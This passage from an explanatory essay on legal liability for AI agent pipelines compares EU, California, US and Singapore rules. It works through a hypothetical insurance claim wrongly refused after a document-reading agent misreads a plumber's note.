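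The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it does not help with an unpaid insurance claim. Suppose several agents control a home's water supply, one misreads a sensor, and the coordinator leaves a valve open. The owner could claim for the flooded kitchen floor under the directive, but would need other law to challenge an insurer's refusal to pay for the same damage.

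### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*).

Under the ban, a company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other companies were at fault. The maker of the document reader could not argue that its model had acted by itself, but it could argue that the insurer had ignored its warnings about handwriting or should have checked the record against the note. AB 316 also creates no new ground for suing, so the customer still has to show that the insurer broke a contract or a duty of care. The law rules out blaming the computer, one of the excuses Nissenbaum listed, but does not resolve the problem of many hands.

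### When the coordinator chooses the suppliers

In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that all such rules assume a single AI system with a known developer. Her example is an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z. No one chose this combination, and any harm may come from their interaction rather than from any one agent. She thinks three established doctrines are hard to apply to such cases.

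The component-parts doctrine in American product liability generally protects the supplier of a sound component that somebody else builds into a dangerous product. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine presupposes fixed parts and an assembler who selected them. This difficulty is real but smaller than it looks, because X designed how the coordinator chooses parts, and a court can examine that design for defects just as it can examine a fixed list of parts. If Y's component was defective, the doctrine doesn't protect Y anyway. The hard case is when every part works as specified and only the combination does harm.

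Respondeat superior makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, often including acts the employers never authorised or even forbade. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate across companies, but overstates the doctrine by saying it requires a principal who authorised the specific actions. The doctrine fits multi-agent pipelines badly because software is not a legal person. The relationship that matters is therefore between companies, and an outside supplier is usually an independent contractor, as was already true before coordinating agents chose suppliers.

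Her third point, about joint liability, is the strongest. When several wrongdoers cause one indivisible harm, the victim can often recover the whole loss from any of them. California keeps this rule for economic losses, though many states have limited it. The victim doesn't have to prove each company's share, but must show that the company being sued contributed through some fault. This may be impossible without a record of the handoffs. In 1948, a California court eased the burden for a man shot by one of two careless hunters by requiring each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters had been careless, while a victim of X, Y and Z may be unable to show that more than one of them was, or even that Z took part.

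Contracts can fill much of the gap. A company owes its customer what it promised, regardless of which software it used. It can then recover its loss from suppliers through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates such clauses with its customers. Contracts don't solve the problem when the victim has no contract with any of the companies, or when the coordinator picked a supplier whose standard terms exclude liability. Srinivasan's argument therefore applies to fewer cases than she suggests, but in those cases existing law may leave the victim with nobody they can successfully sue.

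She proposes compulsory logs of every handoff, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The logs and identities would help under any liability rule, because they supply the evidence needed for joint liability. One liability rule she suggests is a presumption that the coordinator's developer bears the main responsibility. That would not fit the insurer's case well if the insurer had bought the coordinator and written the combining rule itself. A presumption against the company that runs the coordinator would put the burden on the one party that can choose the suppliers, keep the logs and insure the risk.

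### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework aimed specifically at such systems. It is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law and a customer can't sue under it. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, name people who are meaningfully accountable, maintain technical controls while the agent is in use, and give users enough information to act responsibly.

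Guidance of this kind can set out permissions and approval points in detail, which a statute would fix too early. It can also gain some legal force indirectly, because a court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But companies can choose whether to follow it, and it doesn't help a customer whose insurer chooses not to.

### One refusal, three suppliers

Suppose company A supplies the insurer's document reader, company B the coverage agent and company C the fraud agent, while the insurer runs the coordinator. The document reader misses the "no" in the plumber's note, and the coordinator refuses the claim with no human involved. The table applies each regime as if it covered the customer.

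| Regime | The customer and the insurer | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance contract | The insurer owes the payment, whichever agent erred | They owe the customer nothing under it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The customer can contest the automated refusal and, if the insurer relies on the contract or consent, ask for human intervention | Usually processors, so the duties stay with the insurer |
| EU AI Act | No right to an explanation, because household claims are not on the high-risk list | Few duties |
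| Product Liability Directive | No compensation, because the loss is purely financial | Not liable for the refusal |
| California's AB 316 | The insurer can't blame the AI's autonomy | The same ban applies, but each can dispute causation or blame the others |
| US employment law, as in Workday | Doesn't apply to insurance claims | A court could at most borrow the reasoning |
| Singapore's framework | Good practice for the insurer, no right for the customer | Good practice only |

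The customer's best route is a claim under the contract, which doesn't require knowing anything about agents. The GDPR can help prove the case, because the customer can ask for the personal data behind the refusal, find "long-term seepage" in the record, and compare it with the plumber's note. The insurer must also keep personal data accurate. For this customer, a copy of the record would be more useful than an explanation of how the three agents work together.

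The result changes if the mistake was C's. Suppose C scores customers using its own database, built from many insurers' files, and the insurer refuses nearly everyone with a bad score. C would then be a controller in much the same position as SCHUFA. The customer could demand an explanation from C directly, even if an employee of the insurer had signed the refusal.

If the coordinator had picked A from an online marketplace that morning, the customer's rights against the insurer would be the same, but the insurer would have little prospect of recovering what it paid for the floor. It would have no negotiated indemnity, perhaps only A's standard terms, and possibly no record of which version of the document reader had read the note.
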